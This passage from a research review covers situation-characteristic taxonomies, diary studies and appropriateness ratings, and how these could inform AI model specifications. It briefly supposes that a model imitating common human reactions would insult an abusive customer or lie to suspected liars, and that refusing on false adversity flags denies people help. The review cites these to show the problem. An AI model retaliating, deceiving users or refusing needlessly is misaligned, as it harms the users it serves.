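The models' predictions also made different dimensions look more alike, or more opposed, than the participants' own answers did. Predicted Duty and predicted Mating correlated at −0.74, compared with −0.06 in the answers. Predicted Duty and predicted Intellect correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.49. Schoedel and colleagues conclude that each model learned something specific to its dimension, since the predictions were far from identical across all five. That is fair for pOsitivity and Sociality, but the Duty, Intellect and Mating models seem largely to have learned the same distinction between working hours and leisure. Scores like these would therefore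 add little to a specification with separate rules for those three dimensions.

The tweet models made a similar error with words. Job advertisements contain many words about work, so the models scored them high on Duty, even though nobody reading an advertisement has a task to finish. The scores were so high that Serfass and Sherman had to exclude every tweet with a link from their analysis of that dimension, which cut their main sample from about 20 million tweets to under 17 million.

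### Language models as coders

Current language models can use the content of a text in a way that word-counting methods cannot. For example, they can easily distinguish a job advertisement from a complaint about overtime. Researchers have begun using them to code situations in bulk.

In *The Structure of Social Situations*, Bhatia, Yang and Cohen (2026) applied them to more than 20,000 descriptions of interactions between two people. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Uses AI to Examine Social Exchanges and Interactions*, many were short stories that online participants wrote about daily life, including family matters, workplace encounters and mishaps with pets. Others came from blogs, novels, reading-comprehension exams and fiction on social media.

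Language models coded each description for cues (who, what, where and why) and for characteristics from earlier theories. Suppose a woman asks her brother to repay a loan while visiting their mother. The cues would be siblings (who), a request for money (what), a parent's home (where) and getting the loan back (why). The characteristics might be high conflict and moderate duty. The researchers used the codes to derive dozens of situation classes, then related the classes to characteristics such as conflict, power and duty. A class like "relatives in a dispute about money" would have a typical level of each.

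Such a catalogue could be useful to an AI model that has very little information. If a user's first message mentions only a brother and a loan, the typical profile of the class is a reasonable starting estimate, which the model can correct as the user explains more. The catalogue also includes power, which both DIAMONDS and CAPTION lack.

The study found systematic links between cues and characteristics that replicated earlier findings on a much larger scale. Random coding errors could hardly have produced these links, but a shared stereotype could have, because language models supplied both the cues and the characteristics. If a model associates offices with duty, it will rate office stories as involving duty whether or not the characters have anything to do. Human ratings of a sample of the stories would show how much of each link comes from stereotype, but Carnegie Mellon University's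 account gives no figure for agreement with human raters.

The researchers acknowledge that all the texts are in English, that short stories probably leave out more complex and nuanced situations, and that current language models have biases. People also tend to write about unusual events, such as a pet misbehaving, so the frequencies of the classes are unlikely to match those in daily life or in conversations with a chatbot. The taxonomy covers only two-person interactions, so it excludes the sales review with six people.

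### Scores that predict well-being

Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Who We Are, Where We Are*, had a language model score the DIAMONDS dimensions themselves from social media posts by 30 people. They aimed to predict human annotators' judgements of the writer's well-being, which covered 199 of the posts.

The scoring model was DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers prompted it separately for each dimension. Every prompt told the model that it was an expert in situational perception, listed the questionnaire items that define the dimension, and gave two example texts with completed ratings. The model then had to return three things for the new post:

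- a rating from 1 (not at all present) to 9 (highly present)
- a justification
- the phrases in the post that supported the rating

The last of these lets a developer check whether a high Deception score came from something the user described or from a stray word like "cheat" in a message about a card game.

The eight situation scores together predicted well-being moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53. Other language models had estimated 19 measures of the writer from the same posts, such as resilience, depression and satisfaction with life, and these measures alone reached 0.63. Combining the two sets gave 0.62, so the situation scores added nothing to the measures of the person. With so few posts, the difference between 0.62 and 0.63 is not meaningful.

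One reason may be that several of the 19 measures, such as satisfaction with life, are nearly measures of well-being themselves. The situation scores might help more in predicting something else, such as whether the writer would welcome a joke. On the separate official test data, a model with both sets of scores did better than a more elaborate one trained on each writer's history of posts, with an average squared error of 2.78 against 3.42. Soni and colleagues didn't report a result for the 19 measures alone on those data, so it's unclear whether the situation scores contributed to the lower error.

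Predicting well-being tests the ratings only indirectly. pOsitivity was among the three features most closely associated with well-being, and a cheerful post would raise both the pOsitivity rating and the well-being score even if the model was only detecting tone. A direct test would compare the model's ratings with people's DIAMONDS ratings of the same posts, but Soni and colleagues report no such comparison.

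### How close are language models to human raters?

Several tests of related abilities suggest that current models would do well. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate 138 social features in 468 images and 234 video clips from films. They found that its ratings of individual features were similar to those of 2,254 people. The features also related to each other in a similar way in both sets of ratings, whereas the phone models failed on this point.

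*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extracted complex information from text better than hired coders. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' emotion ratings agreed closely with people's, which should help with reading pOsitivity and Negativity.

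Models can also infer some of what people report about themselves. In *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial language models estimated people's Big Five traits from video diaries and recorded streams of thought. The estimates matched the people's own questionnaire answers about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including how well other people's ratings match self-ratings. Situations might be easier to estimate than traits, since Serfass and Sherman argued that a short text reveals more about the situation it describes than about its writer's personality. But a situation score may have to rest on one message, while a personality estimate can draw on many hours of someone's life.

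None of these studies compared DIAMONDS or CAPTION scores with human ratings, and researchers who need dependable scores still use human raters. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 64 scenarios for *HEART-Bench* to test whether AI characters make decisions that suit their personality. Claude, Anthropic's model, expanded outlines written by experts into full scenarios, but two psychology researchers assessed how well the set covered the DIAMONDS dimensions. A developer could have several language models rate the same scenarios and compare the results with human ratings. The experiment would be inexpensive, but two raters are too few to provide a reliable standard, and the scenarios are tidier than most users' messages.

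On the evidence so far, a current model's scores for Duty, Sociality, pOsitivity and Negativity are probably good enough for a rule about tone if the user has described the situation. There is much less reason to trust its scores for Adversity and Deception.

### The dimensions that matter most for caution

Adversity and deception, the dimensions that have been hardest for software to estimate, are also the ones on which errors do the most harm. A model that misses the duty in a message may be a little too chatty with somebody on a deadline, but one that misses adversity may joke with the victim of a threat, and one that misses deception may help a fraudster.

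Schoedel and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures in their study. Adversity and Deception are rare, so the models had few examples to learn from, and people may not answer questionnaires during an argument. The phone also didn't record who else was in the room. Finally, these qualities may depend more on the individual. Earlier studies found that people inside and outside a situation agree less about its Adversity and Deception than about its Duty and Sociality.

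A full account of an argument gives a language model far more information than a phone's location does, and stories and novels can supply many examples of threats and lies. Disagreement between human coders is harder to overcome, because it limits how closely any estimate can match their ratings. In the tweet study, the coders' agreement was .70 for Duty but only .28 for Adversity. If these figures are the reliability of the four coders' average, even a perfect estimate of Adversity would correlate with that average at no more than √.28, or about .53. The models' estimates correlated at .28, roughly half of that maximum. For Duty, they correlated at .72, out of a possible .84. Disagreement therefore explains some of the poor result on Adversity, but the models also fell further short of the maximum on Adversity than on Duty.

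Rarity causes trouble even for an accurate model. Suppose one catches 80% of adverse situations and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which would be far better than anything in the phone study. If 4.6% of situations are adverse, as in that study, then among 1,000 situations:

- 46 are adverse, and the model flags about 37 of them
- 954 are not, and the model flags about 95 of them

Only 37 of the 132 flags (28%) are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the model responds to a flag. A slightly gentler tone would give the other 95 people a kinder reply than they needed, while a refusal would deny them help for no reason. A larger share of flags would be correct on a service for harassment complaints, where adversity is common, so the same score could justify a stronger response there than on a cooking site.

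Deception is also difficult to detect because a competent deceiver removes the cues. Somebody who has forgotten the password to their own email account and somebody who wants to get into an ex-partner's can type the same request for help. Any model must give identical texts the same score, so a better model won't fix this, although more information might, such as a check that the user controls the recovery phone number. For requests like this one, it makes more sense to ask what would happen if the user were lying than to rely on an estimate of whether they are.

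### One party's account

Even a perfect reading of a text gives only the situation as its writer presents it. In one of the example texts in the prompt by Soni and colleagues, an employee complains that a manager blamed them in front of the team for a delay that they say they didn't cause. In their model answer, the researchers rate this 8 out of 9 for Adversity and justify the score by describing "a project delay that was not their fault". They treat the employee's claim as fact, although the text doesn't include the manager's account.

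This is harmless in a study of well-being, since the employee's mood depends on how the episode felt. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) goes further by explicitly targeting the writer's view. Its prompt tells the model to put itself "in the shoes of the writer" and reconstruct how they perceived the situation, and one version adds the writer's personality traits.

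An AI assistant often needs more than a single Adversity score. If the employee wants sympathy, the 8 is the right score to use. If they want help with a formal accusation against the manager, the model needs to consider that the manager might describe the same events as a missed deadline and a fairly mild remark. A specification could require two scores, one for the situation as the user experiences it and one for how it would probably look to somebody who had heard both sides, with a confidence estimate for the second.

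The encouraging results with films don't show whether models can produce that second score, because a film's viewer sees everybody involved. A better test would use quarrels that both parties have described in writing. A model would score each account separately, and researchers would compare its scores with those of raters who had read both. If the model rated the narrator as the injured party every time, its scores would depend more on who wrote the account than on what happened.

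An AI assistant can ask questions, unlike a researcher with a fixed set of posts. Asking "What did your manager say when you explained?" might bring out much that the employee had omitted in anger. The question would help much less if the user meant to mislead the model, since they could invent the manager's reply too.

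## Diary studies of how well the dimensions predict what people do

A situation's scores can help predict behaviour only if people act differently when the scores differ. Psychologists often test this with experience sampling, a kind of diary study in which a phone prompts people several times a day to rate their current situation and behaviour. *Experience Sampling Methods* (Conner, Tennen and colleagues, 2009) describes the method as collecting many reports from each person in natural settings, in or close to real time. A student can therefore rate how dull a seminar is during the seminar instead of recalling it a week later.

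Repeated answers also allow researchers to compare people with themselves. Suppose Ana's situations average 3 for sociality, and she gives one party a 5. A typical model of her behaviour is

behaviour = Ana's usual level + b × (situation's score − Ana's average score) + remainder

If b is 0.3, the model predicts that Ana will be 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 0.6 points more outgoing at the party than she usually is. A habit of rating everything high can't produce this result, because it raises Ana's average as much as her rating of the party. Researchers can also compare Ana's average with other people's averages, but such habits do affect that comparison.

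### A week of text messages

In 2015 Ryne Sherman, one of the psychologists who developed DIAMONDS, and his colleagues published one of the largest experience-sampling studies at the time. According to a university release on Newswise, 208 undergraduates at Florida Atlantic University first completed a personality questionnaire measuring honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. They then received eight text messages a day for seven days. Each time, they rated their situation on the DIAMONDS dimensions and reported how they were feeling (such as happy or sad) and behaving (such as outgoing or reserved). They sent 9,753 responses, about 47 per student and 84% of the possible total.

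Personality and situation each predicted behaviour when the researchers considered both at once. In *Zooming into Real-Life Extraversion*, Breil, Geukes and colleagues (2019) report that individual students acted more sociably in situations they rated higher in sociality, and that students who experienced more such situations were more sociable overall. In *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, Kesberg and Keller (2018) report that students who experienced more deception on average behaved less honestly.

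Sherman's team found very few interactions between person and situation. In such an interaction, a party might make an extravert much louder but an introvert only slightly louder. (The interaction in appropriateness ratings is between a situation and a behaviour.) Sherman said the result surprised the team, since many theories treat person-situation interactions as the most important influence on behaviour.

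Personality leaves much of people's behaviour at any given moment for situations to explain. Breil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which trait extraversion correlated .18 with how extraverted people were at a single moment (3% of the variance) and .42 with how extraverted they were on average (18%). Sherman's team found a similar pattern for outgoing behaviour.

The influences of personality and situation are not fully separate. Kesberg and Keller attribute about 30% of the variance in how the students experienced situations to differences between students, and extraverts reported more situations high in sociality. A person's rating of their own situation therefore contains some information about their personality.

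### Which behaviours the dimensions predict

Rauthmann and colleagues tested the dimensions against behaviour in the later studies of the 2014 paper that introduced DIAMONDS. They picked four behaviours to match each of the Big Five traits. *Predicting Work-related Behaviour from Personality Traits and Situational Characteristics* (Wertheimer, 2022) reports that the situation dimensions predicted these behaviours better than the traits did, and that adding either set to the other improved the predictions. Competitive behaviour, for instance, was more common in situations high in Deception and less common in those high in Sociality. Predicting better than the traits is a good result for the dimensions, because the researchers had chosen the behaviours to suit the traits.

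Wertheimer's own study, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, analysed answers from 256 South African students. Each student described one situation from the previous day, sorted 90 RSQ items by how well they fitted it, and rated their own behaviour from 1 to 9. The answers came from the International Situations Project. Project members have since worked with Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues on *Cultural differences in the personality triad*, which examines personality, situations and behaviour across 62 societies.

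Wertheimer selected seven behaviours relevant to work and compared predictions from the Big Five traits with predictions from five of the DIAMONDS dimensions. The last column of the table gives the situation dimension with the largest standardised coefficient. The .44 for Duty means that a situation one standard deviation higher on Duty went with .44 of a standard deviation more hard work, if the other four dimensions stayed the same. (A standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

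| Behaviour | Variance explained by traits | Variance explained by situation | Strongest situation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being interested in what someone had to say | 3% | 29% | Sociality (.32) |
| Concentrating or working hard | 6% | 26% | Duty (.44) |
| Showing enthusiasm | 9% | 22% | Negativity (−.38) |
| Showing intelligence | 5% | 16% | Intellect (.36) |
| Seeking advice | 2% | 11% | Sociality (.25) |
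| Displaying ambition | 4% | 10% | Sociality and Negativity (both −.21) |
| Trying to control the situation | 2% | 8% | pOsitivity (−.16) |

On average, situations explained about 17% of the variance and traits about 4%. Wertheimer also averaged the multiple correlation, R, which is the square root of each share, and got .41 for situations and .20 for traits. Some of the explained variance is due to chance, because with 256 people even five columns of random numbers would explain about 2%. The traits' 2% for seeking advice and for trying to control the situation is therefore no better than chance. A standard correction lowers the situation's 8% for control to about 6%.

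The comparison also puts personality traits at a disadvantage, because each student reported only one moment. Wertheimer had to choose from 16 behaviours that were not written to match the Big Five, which may be why the traits did worse here than in the 2014 paper. "Work-related" is also a loose description, since the students could have been anywhere the day before, including at dinner.

The table omits Adversity and Deception because Wertheimer dropped both dimensions. Their reliabilities were only .58 and .37, even without the weakest items. Wertheimer also left out Mating as irrelevant to work. The study therefore provides no evidence about Adversity or Deception, the two dimensions on which an AI model's errors would do the most harm.

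### When one person rates both

In most of these studies, the same person rates the situation and their own behaviour, usually within a minute or two, so something about them at that moment, most obviously their mood, could affect both ratings and create a correlation between them. For example, a student in a bad mood may rate a seminar as unpleasant and also describe themselves as withdrawn. If mood correlated .5 with each rating and nothing else connected the two, the ratings would still correlate .5 × .5 = .25. Comparing each person's ratings with their own average doesn't remove this effect, because moods change from one prompt to the next.

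Evidence supports this worry. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) note in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* that several links between situation ratings and behaviour weaken or disappear once researchers account for momentary feelings.

Some dimensions also nearly restate the behaviour they predict. Sociality measures whether social interaction is possible, and people can't be sociable when nobody is there. Intellect includes chances to show intellectual ability, which is very close to the behaviour item "I exhibited a high degree of intelligence". Deception may be the worst case. A student who is lying to a friend can truthfully report that someone is being deceived, so the data will link deceptive situations to dishonesty even though both ratings describe the same lie.

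Wertheimer's results fit this objection fairly well. Three of the four best-predicted behaviours closely match a dimension, while trying to control the situation, which has no close match among the five dimensions, was predicted least well. Enthusiasm is a partial exception, although people are unlikely to say they were enthusiastic in a situation full of bad feelings.

### Reports from other people

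The most direct way to avoid relying on people's ratings of their own behaviour is to have someone else rate it. Breil and colleagues ran two experience-sampling studies of sociable behaviour, with 394 people in the United States and 124 in Germany. In the German study, participants' conversation partners also rated how sociable the participants were. The researchers looked only at real social interactions, so the results don't simply reflect people being more sociable in company than alone.

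People behaved more sociably when a situation was pleasant, took little effort and involved little duty. These effects were stronger for extraverts, so Breil and colleagues found small person-situation interactions where Sherman's team had mostly found none. The same interactions appeared in the partners' ratings of behaviour. One person's mood can't easily explain that, but a shared mood might, because a good dinner could lead both people to see each other as sociable.

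In *Understanding person-situation dynamics at work* (Abrahams, Rauthmann and De Fruyt, 2024), 173 teachers, 98 supervisors and 1,295 students rated the teachers' behaviour, situations and job performance twice a day for about two weeks. Personality and situation characteristics each predicted performance, with only one significant interaction between them. But a performance rating is partly a judgement of how well someone did, and a student who enjoyed a lesson may rate both the situation and the teaching highly.

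Griffo and Colvin avoided self-reports of behaviour by assessing it objectively in the laboratory, and found that it correlated with participants' ratings of the situations. This result and the partners' reports make it unlikely that the whole link arises because the same person filled in both questionnaires. They don't show how much of Wertheimer's 17% would have remained if observers had rated the students' behaviour.

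### Giving everyone the same situation

Bauditz and colleagues tried to separate what happens to people from how they interpret it. They put 186 students at German universities into small groups of strangers, which met on Zoom once a week for six weeks. A research assistant followed a fixed protocol. The early meetings were friendly, with introductions and talk about shared interests. The later ones presented moral dilemmas meant to cause some tension. Because everyone had much the same meeting, differences in their ratings should mostly reflect differences in interpretation.

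Situation ratings were still linked to momentary personality, but the links were small to medium, with b between 0.01 and 0.36. Even at 0.36, rating a situation two points above one's own average goes with a change of only about 0.7 points on a seven-point personality scale. The pattern was nearly the same in the friendly and the tense meetings, with the 40 links in one condition correlating .97 with the same 40 in the other.

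The situations were less standardised than the design suggests, because participants reported their personality states only before and after each meeting, and the earlier report covered whatever they had just been doing. They also described themselves, using pairs of adjectives such as hardworking and lazy, so the study doesn't answer the objection about shared raters and, if anything, strengthens it. When people rate the same meeting differently and those differences correlate with their self-descriptions, the cause could be how they interpreted the meeting or just their mood.

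The same ambiguity affects a study that Bauditz and colleagues review, in which companions who were present also rated the situation. Participants' own ratings predicted their personality states better than the companions' ratings did. Bauditz and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretation drives behaviour, but shared-rater bias would produce the same result. Either way, an AI model is at best in the companion's position, so its ratings of a user's situation will probably predict the user's behaviour less well than the user's own.

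In their other study, Bauditz and colleagues collected 72,211 reports from 1,596 people in daily life, along with cues about who they were with, where they were and what they were doing. The links between situation ratings and personality states varied with these cues, and some reversed direction. A model that predicted behaviour from a Sociality score alone would therefore sometimes get the direction wrong, and would do better if it also considered who the user is with.

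### Which way the cause runs

A correlation between sociality and outgoing behaviour could also arise because outgoing people make situations more social. Someone who starts telling stories at a quiet table may liven it up and then rate the situation as more social. People also choose their situations, as the extraverts in Sherman's study probably did.

*Directionality of Person–Situation Transactions* (Rauthmann, Jones and Sherman, 2016) used diary data to examine whether situations and behaviour at one prompt carry over to the next. The order of events gives some evidence of cause, but it is imperfect because somebody looking forward to a party may be cheerful hours before it starts.

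Experiments are better evidence. When the Zoom study switched from friendly meetings to moral dilemmas, average pOsitivity fell from 3.91 to 3.48 and Adversity rose from 1.25 to 1.46, on scales from 1 to 6. The friendly meetings always came first, so novelty wearing off may explain some of the change. The increase in Adversity was also very small. Researchers can't ethically expose people to threats as serious as some they face in life, so the evidence on strong adversity will probably remain correlational.

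The direction of causation often doesn't matter for prediction. A model can predict that a user at a lively dinner is in a talkative mood whether the dinner caused the mood or the reverse. The direction matters more to a developer who hopes to calm angry users by making the conversation more pleasant.

### Common behaviour and fitting behaviour

Better predictions still wouldn't tell a developer how a model should behave. In *Examining Differences Between Situations of Sociality and Aversiveness on Behavioral Outcomes*, Sanchez (2023) analysed how people in 21 countries described a situation they were in one evening and what they did in it. In more adverse situations, people tended to express negative emotions in their behaviour. A good forecast would take into account that many people have snapped at somebody who criticised them, but that doesn't make snapping fitting, and people who do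 it often apologise afterwards.

Suppose a customer whose parcel is three weeks late starts insulting a company's AI assistant. The conversation is high in adversity, and a model that had learned to do what people commonly do under adversity might insult the customer back. A model that followed the link between deception and dishonesty would behave even worse, because it would lie whenever it suspected a user was lying.

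Sanchez also found that people's behaviour varied more in adverse situations than in social ones. Some people argue, for example, while others go quiet or leave. A model may therefore have no typical human response to copy in adverse situations, where it most needs guidance.

The thesis nevertheless defines behavioural appropriateness as "the extent to which a behavior is elicited across different situations". This measures how widespread a behaviour is, which is not what the word ordinarily means. Under this definition, looking at a phone at a funeral is more appropriate than weeping there, because people look at their phones in more situations than they weep. The definition also gives each behaviour one score for all situations, so it can't show that weeping suits a funeral better than a budget meeting.

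How often people do something is some evidence of a norm, because people often do what others expect of them. Most people in a shop queue wait their turn, and most would say they should. But a diary records waiting in a queue and snapping at a colleague in the same way, so researchers need appropriateness ratings to tell which behaviour is appropriate.

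## Rating studies of which behaviour is appropriate in which situation

In the pioneering study of appropriateness ratings, *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) asked 52 American undergraduates to rate 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each student rated 225 pairings, such as belching in church and reading on a bus.

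The behaviours came from diaries that students had kept for a day. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) lists quiet behaviours such as reading, writing, eating and sleeping, noisy ones such as shouting, arguing, laughing and belching, and also running, jumping, fighting, kissing, crying, talking and mumbling. The situations were also ordinary and included a class, a date, a family dinner, a job interview, an elevator, a football game and one's own room.

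Price and Bouffard found that behaviours, situations and the interaction between them each accounted for a substantial part of the variance in ratings. According to Eriksson and colleagues, differences between raters mattered less, which makes average ratings more useful. If half the students had rated belching in a bar 9 and the other half 0, no student's rating would have been close to the average of 4.5.

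### Situational constraint

Some situations had lower ratings than others across the whole list of behaviours. Price and Bouffard explained this with the concept of situational constraint. To measure it, researchers average the ratings of all the behaviours in one situation, and a lower average means a higher constraint. On a scale that ends at 9, a convenient score is

constraint = 9 − average rating of the behaviours in that situation

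so a party where the behaviours average 7 has a constraint of 2.

Price and Bouffard's second study, with 42 new participants and different methods of measurement, gave initial evidence that the concept was valid. Gelfand and Lun (2013), in *The culture of the situation*, report stronger evidence from a later survey of 33 nations. Participants rated how appropriate behaviours were in different situations, and answered direct questions about the situations, such as how clear their rules about behaviour are. The two measures of constraint correlated highly. For the eight situations used in both Price and Bouffard's study and the American part of the survey, the American constraint scores correlated .92 with those from more than 30 years earlier.

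Constraint is also related to what people expect others to do. *The Search for Predictable Settings*, a set of experiments from 1985, found that people agreed more about what they would do in a situation when its constraint was higher. These experiments concerned predicted behaviour, however. In *Revisiting situational strength*, Li, Balliet and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of whether strong situations really make people behave more alike.

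An average is a flawed measure of strictness because it depends on the list of behaviours. A funeral would look more permissive if the list included hugging, praying and whispering. An average also hides how the ratings are spread. If half the behaviours in one situation score 9 and the other half 0, while every behaviour in another situation scores 4.5, both situations have a constraint of 4.5. But the first has very clear rules, and a newcomer who doesn't know them is much more likely to give offence there.

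### Two equally strict situations

Price and Bouffard's three sources of variance correspond to the last three terms of a simple model:

rating = overall mean + behaviour effect + situation effect + interaction

The two effects are distances from the overall mean. In the invented example below, the figures in brackets are again the predictions without the interaction.

| | Party | Job interview | Funeral | Average |
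|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laugh | 9 (6.3) | 5 (4.3) | 1 (4.3) | 5 |
| Cry | 3 (5.3) | 1 (3.3) | 8 (3.3) | 4 |
| Talk | 9 (9.3) | 9 (7.3) | 6 (7.3) | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 |

The interview and the funeral both average 5, so both have a constraint of 4. Crying averages 4, which is 1.7 below the overall mean of 5.7, and both situations are 0.7 below that mean. The predicted rating for crying is therefore 5.7 − 1.7 − 0.7 = 3.3 in each situation. The actual ratings are 1 at the interview and 8 at the funeral, so the interactions are −2.3 and +4.7.

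An AI model given only the strictness of each situation would treat a job candidate's tears and a mourner's tears identically. It would be too tolerant of the first and much too disapproving of the second. In this example, the interaction between situation and behaviour accounts for 62% of the variance, the behaviour alone for 29% and the situation alone for only 9%. The numbers were chosen to make the interaction large, but it is also large in real ratings.

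### Price's clusters

One way to deal with the interaction between situations and behaviours is to group situations in which the same behaviours are appropriate. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, did this by correlating situations with each other across behaviours. Two situations correlate highly if the behaviours that are relatively appropriate in one are also relatively appropriate in the other.

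In the invented table, the ratings for the party and the interview correlate at .87, because talking is rated most appropriate in both (tied with laughing at the party) and crying least. The ratings for the interview and the funeral correlate at −.28. The method would therefore group the interview with the party, even though the interview and the funeral are equally constrained. Three behaviours are far too few for a real analysis, but the example shows that a situation's constraint and its cluster are different properties.

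Price found four clusters of situations and, by correlating behaviours across situations in the same way, four clusters of behaviours. Some behaviour clusters were uniquely appropriate in particular clusters of situations. If the clusters captured everything important, 16 entries, one for each kind of behaviour in each kind of situation, could replace the separate ratings of every behaviour in every situation.

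A specification with sixteen entries, one per cluster, would be convenient, but it would treat all situations in a cluster the same. Somebody would also have to decide which cluster a new situation belongs to. A wake with drinking and funny stories about the dead man is partly a funeral and partly a party, and placing it in either cluster would lead to mistakes. Scores on dimensions could place it between the two.

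Price came to have "some misgivings" about his work in this area. In a later chapter, he wondered whether the problem was merely interesting to think about or mattered in people's lives. Writing rules for AI models is at least one practical use for this research.

### From a situation profile to a rating

A situation profile can't give appropriateness ratings by itself. A funeral's high Negativity score describes the funeral, and it doesn't tell a model that crying is more fitting there and laughing less. For that, each behaviour needs its own weight on each dimension:

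interaction = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 8 × score 8)

Each situation has a score on every dimension and each behaviour has its own weight for that dimension, so a taxonomy with eight dimensions needs eight weights per behaviour. If all behaviours shared the same weights, a change in a situation's scores would move the predicted ratings of laughing and crying in the same direction, and the formula would be another version of the situation effect.

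Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose people score the three situations from 1 to 7, and give the party 1 for Duty and 1 for Negativity, the interview 7 and 4, and the funeral 4 and 7. Both dimensions then average 4. The situation effect can depend on the same scores, so it is simplest to include it in each behaviour's weights. These equations reproduce the invented table exactly, apart from rounding:

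- laugh = 5 − 1.33 × (Negativity − 4)
- cry = 4 − 1 × (Duty − 4) + 1.33 × (Negativity − 4)
- talk = 8 + 0.33 × (Duty − 4) − 0.67 × (Negativity − 4)

For crying at the funeral, the equation gives 4 − 0 + 1.33 × 3 = 8. For crying at the interview, it gives 4 − 3 + 0 = 1. Duty makes crying less appropriate and Negativity makes it more appropriate, so together they separate the funeral from the interview, which constraint could not do. The exact fit is not evidence for the method, because an equation with two dimensions can always reproduce the ratings of three situations exactly.

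The equations can also be applied to situations nobody has rated for appropriateness. Suppose a patient is waiting for the result of a biopsy, and the wait scores 2 for Duty and 6 for Negativity. The equations give appropriateness ratings of 2.3 for laughing, 8.7 for crying and 6 for talking, which all seem reasonable. A developer could use the old weights and would need only the new situation's profile, which people or a language model could supply.

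But a minute's silence might also score 2 and 6. The equations would again give talking a 6, although nearly everybody would rate it close to 0. Two situations with the same profile get the same predictions, so the method works only as far as the dimensions include whatever makes people's judgements differ. Using all eight DIAMONDS dimensions might help, since the silence is probably lower in Sociality than the wait. But if two situations match on every dimension and differ only in a custom, no weights can give them different predictions.

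### What makes a behaviour inappropriate

In 2023, Eriksson and colleagues tried to explain the behaviour effect. They recruited 555 adults in the United States online, with a reasonable balance of sex, age, education and political views. They used Price and Bouffard's 15 situations and 0 to 9 scale but had 37 behaviours, including all of the original 15 except sleeping, which they left out because a sleeper isn't consciously doing anything. Most participants rated ten randomly chosen behaviours in five randomly chosen situations.

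Participants also stated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each behaviour is loud, is aggressive, takes up space and is pleasurable. The first three are sources of negative externalities, which are costs to bystanders. Pleasure is a positive internality, a benefit to the person doing it. Eriksson and colleagues expected people to weigh both, and combined the four averages into one index:

index = [(6 − loud) + (6 − aggressive) + (6 − takes up space) + pleasurable] ÷ 4

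The subtractions reverse the first three scales, so a high index means that a behaviour is harmless and enjoyable. The table shows the averages for some of the 37, with the index calculated from the published ratings.

| Behaviour | Appropriateness (0–9) | Loud | Aggressive | Takes up space | Pleasurable | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.71 | 4.55 | 4.82 | 4.05 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| Argue | 2.21 | 4.46 | 4.52 | 2.50 | 1.46 | 2.0 |
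| Do a jigsaw puzzle | 3.00 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 3.99 | 3.85 | 3.8 |
| Curse | 3.08 | 3.91 | 4.28 | 1.87 | 2.48 | 2.6 |
| Cry | 4.05 | 3.70 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.1 |
| Laugh | 6.82 | 4.25 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 4.66 | 3.7 |
| Talk | 7.06 | 3.85 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 4.07 | 3.5 |
| Drink water | 7.70 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 4.19 | 4.4 |

The index explained 62% of the variance in the 37 averages. A behaviour that scored one point higher on the index was, on average, 1.83 points more appropriate. Aggressiveness (r = −.71) and pleasure (r = .70) correlated most strongly with appropriateness, and loudness correlated least (r = −.36). For example, laughing is nearly as loud as arguing, but it is more pleasant and less aggressive.

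That is a lot for four simple questions to explain, but they don't account for the rating of doing a jigsaw puzzle. The puzzle's index is slightly higher than that of laughing, so the two should be about equally appropriate, yet the puzzle scores almost four points lower. Doing a puzzle on a bus or in church harms no one, but it makes little sense there. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that other factors matter, and give the example of sex in public, which people disapprove of far more than its noise or pleasure would suggest.

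The 62% also concerns only the averages across situations, so it leaves the interaction unexplained, but the study allows a rough estimate of the interaction's size. The researchers repeatedly divided the 15 situations at random into groups of seven and eight, and calculated each behaviour's average in both groups. In four such divisions, the two sets of averages correlated between .83 and .92. Dividing the raters by sex, age, education or politics gave correlations between .97 and .99. Changing the situations therefore altered the order of the behaviours more than changing the raters did, as expected if there is an interaction.

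Suppose B is the variance of the behaviour effect and I is the variance of the interaction. Averaging over about 7.5 situations divides the interaction's variance by 7.5, so the correlation between the two groups should be roughly

r = B ÷ (B + I ÷ 7.5)

For an r of .92, I is about 0.65 times B, and for an r of .83 it is about 1.5 times B. These figures are slightly too high because they include some rater noise. Still, the interaction seems to be about as large as the differences between behaviours. A specification that gave each behaviour one fixed level of appropriateness would therefore miss much of how appropriateness varies with the situation.

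The four characteristics might also help predict the interaction. Loud behaviour is probably least welcome where people are trying to think, so it should tend to have negative weights on Intellect. If researchers could predict each weight from a behaviour's four characteristics, they would need only 4 × 8 = 32 numbers to estimate the weights of any behaviour, including one that nobody had rated in any situation. A developer would need different characteristics for an AI model, though, because a text message takes up no physical space but can be intrusive, blunt or hard to undo.

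### Ratings fifty years apart

Eriksson and colleagues also used Price and Bouffard's data to compare ratings of 14 behaviours across half a century. Most behaviours were rated somewhat less appropriate than before, and ratings of fighting and arguing fell the most. The index explained 64% of the variance in these changes. Negative consequences for bystanders accounted for the pattern, while pleasure had no detectable effect of its own.

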